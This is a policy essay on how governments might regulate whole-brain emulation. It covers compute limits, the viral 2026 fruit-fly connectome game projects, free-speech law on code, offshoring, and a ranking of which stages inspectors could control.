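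All these figures assume natural speed. Sandberg notes that a slower emulation needs proportionally less computing power, so a project that accepted a lower speed could start earlier. Such a project could also use slower, cheaper memory, and a rule that counted only AI processors might miss it. The Fudan University simulation ran on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120 of natural speed. A person emulated that slowly would be nearly useless as a worker, but could suffer as much in each hour of experience as one emulated at natural speed.

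### Why a limit on processors would miss animals

The next table simply scales the human estimate down in direct proportion. Real models would not scale so exactly, but the gaps are large enough that this hardly matters.

| Model | Scaled by | H100-equivalents at natural speed |
|---|---|---|
| Human emulation | Not scaled | 10,000–40,000 |
| Mouse emulation | 70 million neurons | 8–33 |
| Larval zebrafish emulation | 100,000 neurons | 0.01–0.05 |
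| The 2024 fruit fly model | 50 million synapses | 0.003–0.012 |

A limit of 5,000 H100-equivalents would apply to a human emulation running at natural speed even if the lowest estimate of the computing power it needs is right, but a laboratory could still run at least 150 emulated mice at once. A limit of eight would apply to a single emulated mouse, but eight H100s fit in one server, and thousands of companies and universities own such a server. The fly model doesn't need an AI processor.

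A limit on computing power can help prevent the forced labor or mass copying of emulated people, but it cannot protect emulated animals. Protecting them would require rules that apply to laboratories regardless of the computers they use, as the rules on live animals do.

### When would the controls be tested?

Sandberg's model gives a rough idea of how long a chokepoint would have to last. Among the model's futures in which emulation arrives, it comes before 2053 in 25 percent, before 2064 in 50 percent and before 2080 in 75 percent. The chance of arrival before 2040 is 2.4 percent. With a different set of historical computer prices, the median date moves to 2059 and the chance before 2040 rises to 10 percent. Computers never become good enough in 20 percent of futures in the main version and 51 percent with the other prices.

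The model is more useful for showing how the difficulty of enforcement depends on which technology comes last. When computing comes last, early emulations use so much power that nobody could hide one. In some futures, they use more than the world's electricity supply in 2010. When neuroscience comes last and each emulation needs only $1,000 worth of computing, controlling the hardware would mean controlling ordinary consumer electronics.

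A government should not rely on computing limits alone, because neuroscience now looks likely to be the last requirement for whole-brain emulation to be met. Computing limits would work well, though, if somebody solved the neuroscience next year.

### A fly's nervous system in a video game

Controls on microscopes cannot protect a brain that somebody has already scanned, because anyone with the files can copy them. The best example so far is the map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, which the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia produced with Google and researchers in Cambridge. The journal *Cell* published the map on 3 September 2026 in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026). The preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), had described 166,691 neurons in the brain and the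 nerve cord, which is similar to a spinal cord. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* puts the human labor at 44 years and describes the data as openly available.

Within four days of Google announcing the map, programmers had connected it to the video games Doom and Super Mario 64, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Others soon had simulated flies playing poker, parking a car and solving a Rubik's Cube, according to Business Standard's *From dancing to playing poker* (2026). One simulated fly received $100 in real bitcoin to trade. *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* (Webb, 2026) links to a list of hundreds of such programs.

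The Doom version, Doomfly, depends on a punishment signal. Its creator, Alex Wormuth, converted each frame into input for the model's sensory neurons and the resulting activity into movements and shots. Whenever the character takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons of a type that signals punishment in live flies. PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM* reports that this changes the strength of nearly 4,200 connections in the fly's memory center, and that the game streams around the clock. Wormuth warned that he had no proof the model was learning to survive longer, and an earlier version failed his tests for a conditioned reflex.

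Anyone who wanted to stop these programs would have had very little to seize. *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (Pinheiro, 2026) puts the wiring file in one Minecraft version at about 23 megabytes compressed, no larger than a few photographs, and the file comes with the game add-on. PlayGround.ru reports that a Minecraft version can run one fly in real time on a computer with eight or more processor cores, which many gamers own. Players also did not need much programming skill to make these versions. Jessica Paquette said an OpenAI model had written all the code for her Mario version, and Arie Matsliah of Princeton told reporters that the map's release had coincided with a leap in AI coding tools.

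The owners of the fly connectome map didn't object. Its license lets anyone reuse the data if they give credit, and Nelson Spruston, Janelia's executive director, called the results exciting and fun. Webb felt uneasy, but he thought the simulated fly was unlikely to be sentient and did not want the experiments to stop. He also noticed that one Mario project makes users supply their own copy of Nintendo's game, a restriction that doesn't apply to the fly's connectome.

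### Were the flies emulations?

None of these programs meets the field's baseline for a brain emulation. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* explains that simulations built on a wiring map have to add the information the map lacks or make assumptions about it. The 2024 fly model, which several of the games borrow from, gives every neuron the same settings and multiplies the synapse counts by a single number found by trial and error.

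In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the code he could find for demonstrations of virtual fly brains playing games. Most did not complete the loop from sensation to movement. The fly in Beat Saber, a game about slicing blocks in time to music, had practiced on one song, could not manage others and made little use of what it saw. In other projects, a separate, trainable program handled most of the task, making the connectome irrelevant. Mineault concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly and that the virtual brains were not conscious. His assessment is more convincing than the claim by Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, that the games validated the map's practical value.

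*FlyJack*, a hobby project that plays blackjack using the older FlyWire map, includes an unusually candid list of which of its parts are real. The wiring and the simulated activity are real, but each decision replays one of five simulations that the programmer ran in advance, the leg movements are scripted animations, and the synapses never change.

Realistic movement in a simulated animal is weak evidence that its brain has been emulated. Researchers have connected a worm's connectome to a simulated fly body and trained the combination to walk realistically. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* makes a similar point about Eon's walking fly, whose virtual body had already done much the same without a connectome.

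The flies therefore give little reason to worry about suffering, but they show a fault in the licensing scheme proposed earlier. Hundreds of hobbyists would have broken its registration rule for invertebrate models within a month, most without knowing the rule existed. A better rule would require registration only from institutions, or only for models accurate enough to pass agreed tests.

At ten bytes per synapse, as assumed earlier, a complete mouse model would fit on a single large disk. A human model would take up 4,300 terabytes, nearly 200 million times the size of the Minecraft file, but it would fit on about 150 large disks and could be sent over a ten-gigabit connection in about 40 days. Guarding such data is feasible while a few licensed facilities hold all of it, but no regulator could recover every copy after publication.

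### Is a brain model free speech?

American law could make it hard to forbid publication. In the 1990s, export rules treated strong encryption software as a munition, and anyone who wanted to post it online, where foreigners could download it, needed a license. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code, the form in which people write programs, is speech. The appeals panel agreed in the 1999 decision described earlier, and objected that the licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion and set no firm deadlines. The court later withdrew that decision.

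The rulings that still stand are more balanced. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code but accepted that national security might sometimes outweigh that protection. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court upheld an order that stopped a magazine from posting a program for decrypting DVDs, though the program stayed easy to find elsewhere. The court agreed that code is speech but allowed the order because it targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

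By this reasoning, a law against running an emulation should be fairly safe, since running a program is an act. A law against publishing the rules by which neurons learn would be much harder to defend, because that is ordinary scientific speech. A law that required permission before publishing a brain model would fall in between and would need clear criteria, short deadlines and quick access to a judge. A scan of a particular person is easier to restrict because it contains private information. If the courts recognized an emulation as a person, distributing copies would look more like trafficking than publishing.

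These cases bind only American courts, and they concern penalties for publishing. A funder can still make secrecy a condition of a grant, and a laboratory can choose not to release its data.

### Moving abroad

The encryption controls also pushed work out of the United States. RSA, a leading American encryption company, opened an Australian operation in 1999 to sell strong encryption worldwide. A functional model would also be software, so it would be just as easy to move abroad.

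A human scanning project would be much harder to relocate. It would need a country willing to admit thousands of microscopes and a large specialist staff, with reliable power and a lawful supply of donated brains. Several countries could offer all this, but not without their governments knowing. If a project did relocate, enforcement would therefore become a matter of diplomacy rather than policing, and other governments could respond with trade measures or control of the equipment.

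Computing falls in between. An emulation's owner could rent processors in another country without sending anyone there, but only a limited number of data centers could supply 20,000 linked processors at once. Governments could require the companies that run them to identify large customers, much as banks do. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, so governments could restrict the supply of new processors far more easily than the supply of microscopy equipment.

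### How the chokepoints wear down

As computing gets cheaper, more people will be able to afford the H100-equivalents an emulation needs, even though the number needed stays the same. At $40,000 an hour, running an emulation continuously for a year costs about $350 million. If the price halves every 2.5 years, as in the earlier examples, a year of running would cost about $340,000 after 25 years. A regulator that began by watching a few dozen companies would then have to watch almost every business with a server room. Memory prices may fall more slowly, which would give the regulator more time.

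Better software would reduce the hardware an emulation needs. Deleting weak synapses could cut the memory needed by a factor of two to ten. A developer might also train a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation (distillation). Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate in 2020 was that about 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain's cognitive work. About eight H100 chips could supply that, so if distillation worked perfectly, a limit set for full emulations would become useless.

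Nobody knows whether a small network could reproduce how a person's memories and beliefs develop over months, rather than just their next few seconds of behavior. Researchers in the field would call such a network a simulation, so a law that banned only emulation might not cover it. Its owner would also have a financial reason to argue that it was just another AI system.

AI will probably weaken some of the remaining controls more than others. Automated tracing would eliminate those 300 billion hours of proofreading, and AI could also design better experiments on neurons. But AI cannot make nerve cells mature faster, which takes months, and the chemical preparation of a brain would take several weeks even with unlimited equipment. After very advanced AI arrives, a human emulation would still take a year or more, and most of that time would go to physical work that inspectors could see.

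However, robots might do much of that work. A project with thousands of employees has a safeguard that governments rarely plan for, because any of those employees might report it. That can take many years, as the Soviet germ-weapons program shows, but a laboratory staffed mainly by machines would have few people who could report it.

### Ranking the stages

| Rank | Activity | What an inspector could find | How long the control might last |
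|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scanning a human brain | Hundreds or thousands of fast microscopes | Probably decades |
| 2 | Running a human emulation at natural speed | A large data center, though not easily its purpose | Perhaps 15 to 25 years |
| 3 | Selling an emulation's work | Advertisements, contracts and customers | As long as buyers care whether it is legal |
| 4 | Scanning or emulating a mouse | A few microscopes, or one or more servers | Weak as soon as the methods work |
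| 5 | Building a functional model | Ordinary laboratories and software | Weak already |
| 6 | Copying published brain data | Almost nothing | None |

The lifetimes are judgments based on the arithmetic above and on the assumption that computing keeps getting cheaper at about the rate in the examples. A breakthrough in microscopy or distillation could shorten them sharply.

Scanning brains is easier to restrict than running emulations because scanning is slow physical work that AI can speed up only so much. But regulators would have to stop every illegal scan, since a single undetected one could supply any number of emulations, whereas an unlicensed data center missed one year may still be found the next. The advantage also applies only to brains that nobody has scanned yet. If a country allowed human scans for research and banned them ten years later, the existing files would remain, and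 regulators could control their use only by controlling the computers that run them.

Sales rank third because a business has to reveal itself to its customers. An inspector could pose as a customer and ask for an accountant. It would be hard to prove that the accountant was an emulation and not ordinary AI, since the two might give identical answers. The inspector would need access to the seller's computers, so enforcing restrictions on sales relies on the same powers of entry as enforcing restrictions on running emulations.

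Functional models rank above published data only because they require a large research program, and a funder can withhold the salaries, equipment and time it needs. Once the program's results appear in a journal, they belong in the last row too.
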